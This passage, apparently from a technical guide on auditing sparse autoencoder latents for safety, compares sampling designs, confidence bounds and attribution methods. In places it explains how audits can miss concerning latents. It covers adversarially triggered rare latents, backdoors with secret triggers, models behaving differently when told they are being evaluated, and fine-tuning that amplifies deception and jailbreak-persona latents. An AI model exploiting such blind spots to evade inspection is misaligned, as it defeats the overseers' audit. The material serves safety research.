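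Some dense latents may not have a single correct label. Sun and colleagues found some whose meaning appeared to depend on the document. In one text, a pair of opposite latents seemed to separate facts about casinos from a search for a buyer, and in another, the same pair seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference. Turning such latents up moved the model's writing towards the meaning they had in the current text. When the judge saw examples from a different text instead, it usually could not tell which of the two latents the writing matched. The researchers did not claim to have proved that the latents' meanings depend on context. If they do, the auditor should label each sampled activation in its context, because the same latent could be harmless in one conversation and concerning in another.

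### From activations to tokens

With 300 active latents per token, a limit of 0.3% still allows an average of 0.9 concerning activations per token. If each affected token had only one, as many as 90% of tokens could be affected. If every active latent on an affected token were concerning, only 0.3% of tokens would be affected. One cannot tell from the sample of activations which of these cases holds.

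An auditor who wants a claim about tokens can draw 3,000 tokens at random from the whole body of text and inspect every latent active on each of them. If none is concerning, at most 0.1% of tokens in that text have a concerning latent active. Taking three passages of 1,000 tokens each would not give the same guarantee, because neighbouring tokens tend to share active latents.

This is a stronger result, but it requires much more reading. Three thousand tokens with 300 active latents each have 900,000 activations, many of them from the same latents. The number of different latents depends on how unequal their frequencies are. For illustration, suppose the frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which the millionth most common item is ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth. Templeton and colleagues speculated that this law might be connected to which concepts their dictionaries included. If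 the dictionary has 12 million live latents, the 3,000 tokens would involve about 360,000 different ones. At a minute each, one person would need three years of full-time work to read them.

To bound the share of affected tokens at 0.1% by drawing activations one at a time, the auditor would have to bound concerning activity at one activation in 300,000. That takes about 900,000 clean draws, so it saves no work over sampling whole tokens. Sampling whole tokens also lets the auditor see all the active latents together, with the text that activated them.

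A machine could do the first reading, but its false alarms would add up across the latents active on each token. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless latents and its mistakes are independent, about 95% of tokens with 300 harmless active latents will have at least one flag. People would then have to check 3,600 flagged latents (1% of 360,000), which would take 600 hours at ten minutes each.

We can infer little about whole conversations even from a clean result. If 0.1% of tokens are affected, every 1,000-token conversation could contain one affected token. Supporting a claim about conversations requires sampling conversations at random and inspecting every active latent in each one.

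### The cost for rare latents

Weighting makes the sample less likely to include rarely active latents, which may be the most important ones to find in a safety audit. In the example with 12 million live latents and 300 active per token, the average latent is active on one token in 40,000. Weighted sampling is more likely than uniform sampling to select latents that are active more often than this, and less likely to select those that are active less often.

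A latent that is active once in a billion tokens has a 1 in 12 million chance of coming up in a single uniform draw. Its share of the activity is one billionth divided by 300, or 1 in 300 billion, so it is about 25,000 times less likely to come up in a weighted draw. It would also usually have counted as dead, so it might never have entered the population. A latent active once in ten million tokens is a more typical rare member of the live population, and it is still 250 times less likely to come up in a weighted draw than in a uniform one.

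The table compares three samples from this dictionary. The number of latents to read uses the same assumption about Zipf's law.

| | 1,000 latents | 1,000 activations | 3,000 whole tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different latents to read | 1,000 | about 870 | about 360,000 |
| Limit if the sample is clean | 0.3% of latents | 0.3% of activity | 0.1% of tokens |
| Chance of including a latent active on 1% of tokens | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 30 | almost certain |
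| Active once in 10 million tokens | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 3,300 |
| Active once in a billion tokens | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 300 million | 1 in 330,000 |

If activity follows Zipf's law, the rarest 500,000 or so latents would account for only 0.3% of it. All of them could be concerning without exceeding the limit set by 1,000 clean activations. The same number of clean uniform draws would allow up to 36,000 concerning latents. Neither limit is stricter in general, because one applies to the share of activity and the other to the number of latents. An auditor can use both kinds of draw in one design.

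Research on dictionaries also tends to exclude rare latents. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 latents from a dictionary of about a million and kept only those that had at least 15 activating examples in two million tokens and stayed active when the examples were shortened. This left 2,061 latents. The filters suited their experiment, but they may mean that findings about how well latents behave apply mainly to the more frequent ones.

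### The limit applies to one body of text

How often a latent activates depends on the text, so a weighted limit applies only to the distribution of inputs it was sampled from. An auditor has to state which tokens the sample could have included. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the released dictionaries for Gemma and Llama models exclude the special tokens that mark the start, end or padding of a text, and those for Qwen models filter out unusually large activations, with no exact threshold given. If a sample follows the same rules, its limit does not cover the excluded tokens.

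The auditor also has to state which latents could have been sampled. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used Goodfire's dictionary of 65,536 latents for Llama 3.3 70B but found descriptions for only 61,521. They suggest this may be because Goodfire removed many harmful features. An auditor who sampled only the activations of described latents could therefore get a clean result partly because someone had already removed the unsafe ones.

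A deployed model handles far more inputs than were tested, even if the kind of input stays the same. A limit of 0.1% of tokens allows a million affected tokens in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, treat this problem of scale separately from changes in the kind of input. They estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, even when its answers were nearly always safe, and extrapolated from the ten riskiest queries. Their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000.

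When each latent in a sample is classed only as concerning or not, there is no such trend to extrapolate. An auditor could instead measure how close a concerning latent came to activating on each token, and use those measurements to forecast the largest value on a longer text. This would work only for latents the auditor already knew to be concerning.

The limit is weaker when the inputs change. Suppose no token, taken together with its context, is more than r times as common in deployment as in the audited text. If at most 0.1% of audited tokens are affected, then at most r × 0.1% of deployed tokens are. The limit is 1% for r = 10 and 100% for r = 1,000. In practice r is hard to estimate, and it is infinite if users send anything that could not have appeared in the audited text.

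Small changes to a prompt can change how often latents are active. Jiang and colleagues compared collections of text by calculating, for each latent, the difference between collections in the share of documents on which it was active. In one test, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming problems, with or without a short system prompt telling it that it was being evaluated. They used the latents to find differences in its answers, and another model then checked those differences. With the prompt, structured thinking was 19 percentage points more common, and formal, academic definitions were 18 points more common. An audit that uses only test-like prompts may therefore sample a different mix of latents from the one active in ordinary use.

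Fine-tuning can change the frequencies too, even if the text stays the same. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) applied dictionaries trained on base models to the chat versions of the same models. On the roughly 13 to 17% of tokens where the two versions' activations differed substantially, only 10 to 50% of the latents active in either version were active in both. They also identified the 64 latents most selective for harmful over harmless prompts in each version of a small Gemma model, and only five were the same.

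This sensitivity is useful to a company comparing a model before and after safety training. With a fixed dictionary, uniform prevalence hardly changes, but weighted prevalence can rise or fall as the model uses existing latents more or less often. The dictionary's reconstructions become somewhat less accurate, though. Galichin and colleagues found that the unexplained variance rose by about 7 to 8% when they moved from a base model reading web text to a chat model reading conversations.

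There is evidence that harmful changes can appear in this way. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had been trained to give incorrect advice and then misbehaved more broadly. The researchers ranked latents by how much their average activation rose after this training and found one for a "toxic persona". Increasing its activation in the original model caused similar misbehaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that such training amplified latents for deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas in four open models. Increasing the activation of individual latents produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in aligned models.

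A weighted audit of the original model could give these latents almost no weight, and its limit would not apply to the fine-tuned version. The auditor would have to measure the frequencies again after each round of training, preferably on the same text, so that changes in the inputs are not mistaken for changes in the model.

Even the weakened guarantee fails when an adversary chooses the inputs. Someone who knows a phrase that activates a rare latent can send it in every message, so a latent that was active on one audited token in a billion may become active in every conversation that person has. The auditor can add jailbreaks and other hostile prompts to the audited text and report a separate limit for them, but that limit covers only attacks like the ones collected. It would not cover a backdoor with a secret trigger, because the people collecting the prompts would not know the trigger.

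### Weighting by activation strength

Frequency counts a barely active latent as much as one at its maximum. A variant weights each activation by its strength. If aᵢ is the average strength of latent i when it is active, the strength-weighted prevalence is

Σ fᵢaᵢyᵢ / Σ fᵢaᵢ

The auditor draws activations with probability proportional to their strength, so the zero-hit bound limits concerning latents' share of total activation strength. Suppose a concerning latent and a harmless one are each active on 1% of tokens, but the concerning one has a strength of 1 and the harmless one a strength of 9. The concerning latent accounts for half of their activations but only a tenth of their combined strength.

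Templeton and colleagues give some support for this. They thought the largest activations affected behaviour most, and did not expect very weak ones to mean much. In other experiments, they had rounded small activations down to zero without making the reconstruction much worse.

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) uses the same kind of weighting to measure whether a latent responds to one class of input. If a latent is active on 60 inputs from its main class at strength 5 and on 40 others at strength 1, its unweighted purity is 60%. Weighting by strength raises this to 300/340, or 88%. The higher figure fairly describes what the latent mostly responds to, but it gives little weight to the 40 weaker inputs, which could be the concerning ones.

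Activation strengths also need a common scale. Doubling a latent's activity and halving the length of its direction leaves the autoencoder's reconstruction unchanged but doubles the latent's weight in the sample. Templeton and colleagues avoided this by multiplying each latent's activity by the length of its direction. Unusually large activations on a few tokens could still dominate the total, so the rules for excluding tokens matter more when weighting by strength than by frequency.

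A latent's activation strength can also be a poor guide to its influence on the output. Some of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied lie in a part of the activation space that is large in magnitude but has little direct effect on which token the model predicts next. To measure a latent's influence, the auditor has to change the latent and see how the output changes.

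## Weighting the sample by effect on the model's output

A latent that is active on every other token may hardly affect what the model writes, while a weakly active one may determine an answer. Sparse autoencoder training does not prevent this because, as Bricken and colleagues pointed out, it does not use the latents' downstream effects. An auditor who cares mainly about the output can measure those effects and sample latents in proportion to them.

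### Ablation and attribution

The auditor first chooses a number, m, that summarises the output. A common choice is the difference between the model's scores for two possible next tokens, such as "yes" minus "no". Ablation sets one latent to zero, runs the rest of the model again and records the change in m. If latent i has activity cᵢ and direction **f**ᵢ, and **x** is the activation at that token, then

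ablation effect = m(**x**) − m(**x** − cᵢ**f**ᵢ)

Attribution estimates this change without removing anything. It uses the gradient of m, written **g**, which gives the rate at which m changes as each number in **x** changes:

attribution = cᵢ × (**g** · **f**ᵢ)

Suppose m depends on two latents with activities a and b, so that m = 0.05a + 4b − b² − 1, and the model answers "yes" when m is positive. With a = 8 and b = 0.5, m is 1.15. Removing the strongly active latent lowers m to 0.75 and leaves the answer unchanged, while removing the weakly active one lowers m to −0.6 and changes the answer to "no". Attribution gives 0.4 for the strong latent, which is its true effect. For the weak one it gives 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, a little below the true effect of 1.75, because the b² term makes m nonlinear in b.

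Attribution takes far less compute than ablation. A passage of 1,000 tokens with 300 active latents per token has 300,000 activations, and ablating them one by one takes 300,000 runs of the model. Attribution takes one forward and one backward pass to get the gradient at every token, plus another backward pass for each further choice of m. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, therefore use attribution as a filter. They rank a model's components by the size of their attributions and then intervene directly on the highest-ranked ones. This exposes false alarms but not components that attribution ranked too low.

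### Kobe Bryant and the Lakers

Templeton and colleagues compared the measures on a prompt that asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They took m to be the score for "Sacramento" minus the score for "Albany" and ablated every active latent. The five largest effects came from latents for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which roughly match the steps a person would take to reach the answer.

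Activity did not reliably identify these latents. The Lakers latent ranked 70th by activity, the California one 97th and the Los Angeles one 162nd. Three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attributions. When the prompt asked for the team's biggest rival instead, the Bryant and Lakers latents still had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect. The effects therefore reflected a latent's relevance to the question, not just its association with Bryant.

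The researchers called the example somewhat cherry-picked. When they replaced "Albany" with other words, the top latents were sometimes about trivia questions or geography in general. Across this prompt and one about a man's feelings, attribution correlated with ablation effects at about 0.81, and activity at about 0.12.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) reports later, broader tests of four open models on eleven tasks, including factual recall and arithmetic. When ablating a single latent changed the output, attribution predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases. A linear fit between the latent's activity and the answer's probability was right in only 17 to 35%, partly because it often predicted no change.

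In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the language people commonly speak in Turkey. Ablating the latent that a statistical method ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, although this ablation changed the activations only a quarter as much. They picked this example after seeing their overall results, so the percentages in those results are better evidence.

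*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found even closer agreement, with a correlation above 0.999 between attribution's estimates and the true effects of about 2,500 latents at each of two layers of GPT-2. Zhang and Wang swapped names in 50 sentences and replaced each latent's activity with its value from the altered sentence. But *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found a weak relationship (R² = 0.27) for connections between a model's components, and attribution overestimated their effects about twofold.

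Attribution therefore seems to give good estimates of the effect of removing one latent at its ordinary strength, but it works less well for large changes. When Guo and colleagues pushed latents to five times their highest observed activity, the estimate was wrong by more than half for most of them. None of these tests focused on latents for deception or other dangers.

### What a clean sample supports

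Let eᵢ be the average absolute attribution of latent i over a stated body of text, counting it as zero wherever the latent is inactive. As before, yᵢ is 1 for a concerning latent and 0 for any other. The effect-weighted prevalence is

q = Σ eᵢyᵢ / Σ eᵢ

The auditor computes the attribution of every activation in the text, draws activations with probability proportional to the absolute value of their attribution, and inspects the latents they belong to. The probability q of drawing a concerning latent is therefore the share of the total measured effect that concerning latents carry. If n draws find no concerning latents, the zero-hit bound limits q to about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 1,000 draws, that limit is 0.3% of the total measured effect on that text.

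The auditor has to multiply a latent's activity by the gradient of m along its direction on each token before averaging. Suppose a latent is active on 1% of tokens with a strength of 10, and the gradient is 2 on those tokens and 0 elsewhere. Its average attribution is 0.2. Multiplying its average activity (0.1) by the average gradient (0.02) would give 0.002, which is 100 times too small. Guo and colleagues show that the difference is the covariance between activity and gradient, and that it can exceed the product of the averages for rarely active latents.

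The limit also applies to attribution, which only estimates the ablation effect. If every estimate were within a factor of two of the true effect, concerning latents could account for up to 1.2% of the total ablation effect. This is still a useful limit, but nobody has established such an error bound for every latent in a dictionary.

### One prompt in a million

Even if concerning latents account for only a small share of the total effect, they can completely control some answers. For example, if the absolute effects of all latents add up to the same amount on every prompt, concerning latents could supply all of the effect on three prompts in a thousand without exceeding a limit of 0.3% of the total.

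The table compares three latents in a dictionary of 12 million. The last column weights each latent by its maximum effect on any prompt in the text instead of its average effect. Its values are based on the assumption that these maximums average 0.5 across the dictionary.

| Latent | Effect when active | Prompts affected | Share of total effect | Chance of appearing in 1,000 draws, average effect | Chance in 1,000 draws, maximum effect |
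|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | 0.02 | All | 0.1% | 63% | 0.0003% |
| Tax law | 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.05% | 39% | 0.02% |
| Rare but decisive | 20 | 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The decisive latent fully controls the answer on one prompt in a million, but the comma latent has a thousand times its weight. In a deployment with a billion prompts, the decisive latent would determine a thousand answers. The auditor would need about three million clean draws to bring the limit down to the decisive latent's share of the total effect.

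Weighting by maximum effect is better suited to this danger. After 1,000 clean draws, it limits the number of latents like the decisive one to at most 900, compared with 3,000 for weighting by average effect and 36,000 for uniform sampling. All three limits are far too high to rule out a single such latent.

A latent's maximum effect is also harder to measure than its average, because the text must include a prompt on which the latent is decisive. If one prompt in a million qualifies, it takes about three million random prompts to have a 95% chance of including one. Attribution makes it feasible to estimate effects on that many prompts, but a single large overestimate can set a latent's maximum, so it makes sense to check the largest values by ablation before using them as weights.

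Averaging causes the same problem in research on circuits. Kramár and colleagues found a few components that had a real effect on only one prompt, such as those that responded to a particular name. These components looked unimportant when their effects were averaged over all the prompts. Kramár and colleagues noted that whether this is desirable depends on the goal. It is usually undesirable in a safety audit.

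### Which output to measure

Suppose a model is writing a script and gives a probability of 1% to a command that deletes the user's files. Removing one latent lowers this to 0.01%, so the log probability of the command, a common choice for m, falls by 4.6. If the other probabilities keep their proportions, a harmless next word rises from 50% to 50.5%, and its log probability rises by only 0.01. An auditor who measures effects on the harmless word therefore gives this latent about 1/460 of the weight it would get if the auditor measured effects on the command.

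To measure the harmful output, the auditor must know what it would be, which is a problem for an audit meant to find unanticipated dangers. The auditor could instead measure how much the whole set of next-token probabilities changes. The usual measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, is about 0.036 in this example. The divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient at the unmodified activation is zero and attribution would give every latent zero weight. The auditor would therefore have to use ablation or a more elaborate estimate.

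An audit that measures effects only at the last token of the prompt would miss latents that act only at earlier tokens. In three of the four models that Guo and colleagues studied, about a third of the latents selected by the statistical method affected the answer even though the linear fit predicted almost no change. Nearly all of these latents were inactive at the last token, the only one the fit used. They acted at earlier tokens, and later layers carried information forward from there.

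### Cancelling signs and flat gradients

A latent that raises m by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest has an average effect of zero, so the weights use absolute values. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value for each pair of prompts before averaging. Within a passage, the auditor also needs to take the absolute value of the effect on the output at each token before summing, because opposite effects at different tokens could otherwise cancel.

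Cancellation can also happen inside the network. Suppose a component raises m by 5 directly but lowers it by 4 through a later layer, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect reduction as 5, the attribution is zero. Kramár and colleagues address this by running one backward pass for each layer in the model, with the gradient through that layer blocked, and averaging the absolute values of the results.

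They also found that attribution fails when a component has pushed an attention weight, which sets how much one token draws on another, close to its limit. For example, if a latent adds 10 to a score that would otherwise be 0, and the model converts the score into a number between 0 and 1 with the usual S-shaped curve, the result is 0.99995. Removing the latent would lower the result to 0.5, but attribution predicts a fall of only 0.00045, which is about 1,100 times too small, because the latent has pushed the score to where the curve is nearly flat.

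To detect such errors, Zhang and Wang add to the estimate a second-order term that accounts for how the gradient changes along the direction of the intervention. Their reliability score is the size of this term divided by the size of the original attribution, and they suggest distrusting attributions that score above about 0.3. The latent in the example scores 5. A single correction would still give an estimated fall of only 0.003, but their multi-step version, which recalculates the gradient and the correction at several points along the intervention, gives 0.45 with five steps.

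In one test on a small Pythia model, the 0.3 threshold flagged 89% of the attributions that were wrong by more than half, and 40% of all the components tested. The components were attention heads and neurons, so the rates may differ for latents. An auditor could correct the flagged estimates before drawing the sample, but correcting millions of them would use up much of the computation saved by using attribution instead of ablation.

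### Latents that act together

Adding up the effects of single latents assumes that they act separately. If either of two latents is enough to make the model lie, removing one changes nothing because the other still works, so both have an ablation effect of zero. A sample weighted by those effects would never include either latent, and the limit of 3/n would hold even with both present in the model. If the lie instead requires both latents, removing either one prevents it, so the whole effect is attributed to each.

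Testing latents in pairs would reveal both cases, but 300 active latents at a single token form 44,850 pairs. Zhang and Wang likewise leave interactions out of their correction, because the number of calculations needed to measure them grows with the square of the number of components.

Later layers can also compensate when a latent is removed, so the output may hardly change even though the latent normally contributes to it. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that this could hide important components from their measure. One alternative is to hold the later layers fixed and count only a component's direct contribution to the output. But a component at an earlier token makes no direct contribution, so this method would miss latents there that supply information for a later step.

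Kramár and colleagues also check whether the ranking has missed components with large effects. They set aside the components with the highest attributions and intervene on random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the largest effect among the remaining components. This takes much less computation than testing components individually, because every subset provides information about every component.

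An auditor could apply the method to a dictionary to complement a sample of labels. They could read the latents with the largest effects and then bound the average effect of any unread latent, whatever it represents. But the method relies on effects being roughly additive, so it is vulnerable to the same interactions. It also bounds only an average, so it would easily miss a latent that decides the output on one prompt in a million.

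### Large effects that come from the dictionary

Some latents have large ablation effects because of how the autoencoder divides up the activations. In the middle layers of many models, a few enormous values make most of the variation in the activations lie along a single direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows that an autoencoder often rebuilds this direction from dozens of latents, each pointing partly along it and partly elsewhere. The parts pointing elsewhere cancel when all the latents are present, but ablating one latent stops these parts from fully cancelling and damages the model's predictions.

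In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects had no counterpart in a dictionary trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Across ten models, the latents that jointly reconstructed the dominant direction were about 1% of the live latents but had between 2 and 66 times their proportional share of the total ablation effect. If 1% of a dictionary's latents have 50 times their proportional share, half of an effect-weighted sample will be latents that mostly reflect chance in training.

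Each dictionary had only 38 to 106 of these latents, so an auditor can read them all and sample from the rest. The study also found that leaving out latents aligned with the dominant direction, at most 4% of the live ones, made the ranking much more reproducible. Between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 then had a counterpart in another run. A few models, including the two Gemma models, had little of the problem to begin with.

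The value that replaces a latent's activity also affects the ranking. When the researchers replaced the activity at every token with a random value from that latent's own range, only 4% of GPT-2's top 50 latents reappeared in another run. When they replaced it only at tokens where the latent was already active, 83% reappeared. An audit report should therefore specify the replacement as well as the output.

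### Measures that need no text

All the measures so far depend on a body of text, so a latent that never activates on it gets no weight. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, work from the weights of the model and the autoencoder instead. To find which words a latent promotes, they compute

**u**ᵢ = N(**f**ᵢ)W

Here W is the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for every token, and N is the rescaling that the model applies just before W. A large entry in **u**ᵢ means that the latent pushes the model towards the corresponding token. They also compare the direction that a latent detects with the model's representations of input words, and the latent's output direction with the weights of the next attention layer.

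They checked the predictions by ablation in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. When a latent's top words formed a coherent group, they removed the latent on the passage where it was most active and measured the change in the score of its top word. For comparison, they removed another latent from the same layer that had no such group, was active at the same token and was matched for size. The latent with the coherent group had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Its median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other latent.

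By Liu and Deng's criteria, only about a quarter of latents in the Gemma models had a coherent group of output words, though this share depends on thresholds they chose partly by inspection. In Llama, almost no latents in the early layers met the criteria, but more than half did in the last. Many of the remaining latents may work through attention. Removing latents that the weights linked to the next layer's attention typically changed that attention at least nine times as much as removing matched latents did.

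An auditor could weight a sample by how strongly each latent promotes a list of dangerous words. If the sample contained no concerning latents, the auditor could bound their share of the total weight without assuming which prompts users send. But the weights measure only how strongly a latent would promote those words if it were active, not how often or how strongly it activates. A list of words is also a poor test for deception, because a lie can use the same words as an honest answer.

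The calculation is most useful for latents that the other measures cannot score. It could score each of the roughly 22 million dead latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, including any that respond only to a trigger nobody has tried. But these latents are from the model's middle layer, and much of their effect on the output would pass through later layers that the calculation leaves out.

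## Stratified and mixed samples

A uniform sample puts an upper bound on the number of concerning latents, and a weighted sample puts one on their share of the activity or of the effect on the output. An auditor who wants both bounds can draw both samples, as long as the stated confidence applies to both claims together. The auditor can also stratify the dictionary, dividing it into groups and sampling each one separately.

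### Dividing the dictionary into groups

The groups can be based on anything the auditor knows about every latent before inspecting it, such as its activation frequency, its causal importance or the label a machine gave it. Let W_h be group h's share of the population, p_h its prevalence and n_h the number of latents inspected in it. The overall prevalence is the sum of W_h p_h over the groups. The probability that every group's sample is clean is about

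exp(−(n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …))

This falls to 5% when the sum in the brackets reaches 3. The highest overall prevalence compatible with a clean result is therefore the largest value of W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + … for which n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + … is at most 3. The worst case puts all the concerning latents in the group with the fewest inspections relative to its size. That group's prevalence is then 3/n_h, and the combined limit is

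p ≤ 3 × max(W_h/n_h)

The table applies this to 12 million live latents in three frequency groups. In both designs, 1,000 latents are inspected and none is found concerning. Each limit holds at 95% confidence on its own.

| Group | Latents | Proportional sample | Limit | Sample favouring common latents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1 million | 83 | 3.5% | 800 | 0.37% |
| Medium | 5 million | 417 | 0.72% | 100 | 2.95% |
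| Rare | 6 million | 500 | 0.60% | 100 | 2.95% |
| All | 12 million | 1,000 | 0.30% | 1,000 | 1.48% |

Oversampling the common latents makes the limit for that group about nine times tighter but the overall limit five times looser. For a given amount of reading, proportional samples give the lowest overall limit, the same as a uniform sample gives. An auditor should oversample a group only to learn more about it, or because it seems most likely to contain unsafe features.

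Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest a simpler calculation, which divides the permitted error among the groups, bounds each group separately and adds up the results. It works whether or not there are hits, but for the proportional sample above it gives 1.2% instead of 0.30%. The bound is looser because it allows all three groups to be at their limits at once, in which case a clean sample would be far less likely than 5%.

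When there are hits, the tighter approach requires searching through the ways to distribute the concerning items among the groups. *Inference about binary populations from stratified samples*, a chapter of statistical teaching material, counts about 63 quadrillion ways to distribute 300 items among ten groups of 400. Its method avoids the search by building the worst case one item at a time. But it combines the groups' results in a way that would replace the 3 in the formula with 6.3 for three clean samples, so it is better used only for samples with hits.

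A stratified sample can also give a slightly less precise estimate than a simple random sample. *Why stratification may hurt, & how much* (2008) shows that this loss of precision is limited when the sample is proportional. Unless the groups are tiny, the variance is no higher than that of a simple random sample drawn with replacement, which is almost the same as sampling without replacement when the dictionary has millions of features.

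### The Boltz-1 sample

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* used a stratified sample to study interpretability, not safety. The researchers wanted to know whether latents that reappear across training seeds are easier to interpret. They took the latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency, divided them into three equal groups and drew 50 from each. Of the 150 latents, 141 passed a screen that removed those active too densely or in too few proteins.

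A language model was then shown sets of five protein fragments, four that activated the latent and one chosen for a different latent, and tried to pick the odd one out. It was right at least half the time for 17 latents, whereas guessing would be right a fifth of the time. Those 17 included nine of the 17 latents that reappeared reliably across seeds and eight of the other 124.

Their earlier comparison found no such difference because it drew on the high-frequency band, where almost nothing was interpretable. A broader sample did show a correlation, but partly because latents for single amino acids are both reproducible and easy to interpret. The researchers then stratified by frequency and focused on the lower band, where a test that needed fewer resources had shown the strongest effect. They warn that their figures come from a band they chose knowing that reproducibility helps there.

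A safety auditor could make the same mistake and find no concerning latents because they are rare or unreadable in the sampled band. Stratifying over the whole range prevents this. If the 141 latents had come from a safety audit and none had been concerning, the limit would have been 2.1% for the sampled band but about 61% for the whole dictionary, because the sample could not have included the other three-fifths of the latents.

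### Two kinds of draw in one audit

Suppose an auditor draws 500 latents uniformly and 500 in proportion to activation frequency, and finds none concerning. Separately, each sample gives a limit of 0.60% at 95% confidence, on the number of latents in one case and on the activity in the other. To hold both at once with 95% confidence, the auditor can divide the permitted error equally, allowing each limit 2.5%:

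1 − 0.025^(1/500) ≈ 0.74%

So at most 0.74% of latents are concerning, and concerning latents account for at most 0.74% of activity, with 95% confidence in both claims together. In the large dictionary, the bound on concerning latents is 88,000, compared with 36,000 if all 1,000 draws had been uniform.

Splitting the error is simple, but it gives slightly looser limits than necessary when neither sample has a hit. If p is the uniform prevalence and q the weighted one, the chance of no hits in either sample is about exp(−500(p + q)). An auditor who planned to pool the samples could therefore conclude that p + q is at most 0.6%, so neither p nor q exceeds 0.6%. But a hit in either sample would then raise the limits on both.

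Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use a different method for a series of nested searches that also works here. The auditor fixes the targets in advance, say 0.6% for each claim, and ranks the claims by importance. The auditor then tests each claim in turn at the full 95% confidence level and stops at the first failure. The auditor would lose only the second claim after a hit in the weighted sample, but both claims after a hit in the uniform sample.

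### Estimating the unweighted fraction from weighted draws

When a weighted sample does contain hits, the auditor can still estimate the ordinary prevalence by giving less weight to latents that were more likely to come up. Let πᵢ be the probability that a single draw selects latent i, N the number of live latents, and yᵢ 1 for a concerning latent and 0 for any other. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator is

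p̂ = (1/n) Σ yᵢ/(Nπᵢ)

with the sum taken over the n draws. Latent i contributes yᵢ/(Nπᵢ) with probability πᵢ, so its average contribution per draw is yᵢ/N, as in a uniform sample. The related Horvitz–Thompson estimator counts each selected latent once and divides by the probability that it enters the sample at all, which suits draws without replacement.

An estimate that is right on average can still vary widely from sample to sample. With 1,000 draws weighted by frequency from the dictionary with 300 active latents per token, a hit on a latent active on 1% of tokens raises the estimate by only 30 latents, but a hit on one active once in ten million tokens raises it by three million, a quarter of the dictionary. Hits on such rare latents are extremely unlikely, so the estimate is usually too low and very occasionally far too high.

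A mixed sample largely fixes this. If each draw is equally likely to be uniform or weighted, πᵢ is at least 1/(2N), so a hit counts at most twice as much as it would under uniform sampling. The rare latent would then raise the estimate by at most 24,000.

If there are no hits, every term in the sum is zero. The estimate and the usual measure of its error are then also zero, so an interval calculated from them runs from zero to zero. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records match a description, points out that the sample cannot justify such certainty. It instead reports a zero-hit bound at 90% confidence.

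*First-Crossing Reduction and Inference for No-Rescue Effects under Deterministic Rescue* (2026) simulated samples of 1,000 that averaged 0.5 events each. About 60% of the samples had no events. In those samples, standard upper limits were zero, including those from the bootstrap (which resamples the data to estimate the error). As a result, nominal 95% limits covered the true rate in only 39.5% of all samples.

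The correct limit from a clean weighted sample is 3/n multiplied by the largest value of 1/(Nπᵢ), or somewhat less if few latents have that value. The stratified formula is a special case. Pure frequency weighting gives a very loose limit on the number of latents, because half a million rare latents can together account for 0.3% of the activity. For the half-uniform mixture, the limit is 0.6% of latents.

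Uneven weights also make a sample less informative than its size suggests. A common measure, from the statistician Leslie Kish, is the effective sample size

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is 1/(Nπᵢ) for each draw. With equal weights it is simply n. If activation frequencies follow Zipf's law, as in the earlier example, 1,000 frequency-weighted draws are worth about 120 uniform ones for estimating prevalence, and 1,000 draws from the mixture are worth about 600.

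The effective sample size describes the precision of an estimate and should not be used in the rule of three. The stratified sample that favoured common latents has an effective sample size of 236, which would give a limit of 1.27% if used in the rule. The correct limit is 1.48%, because the concerning latents could all be in the rare group.

### What financial auditors do

Monetary-unit sampling (the dollar-unit sampling described earlier) combines weighted draws with a group of items that the auditor checks in full. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023) offers it as one of two statistical methods for auditing EU-funded projects. The auditor divides total spending by the number of draws to get a selection interval, and audits every project whose spending exceeds the interval. The auditor then recalculates the interval for the remaining projects and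 samples them in proportion to their value.

For 1,000 draws from a dictionary with 300 active latents per token, the equivalent interval is 0.3 activations per token, so the auditor would read every latent active on more than 30% of tokens. Random draws would probably select most of these latents anyway, some of them several times.

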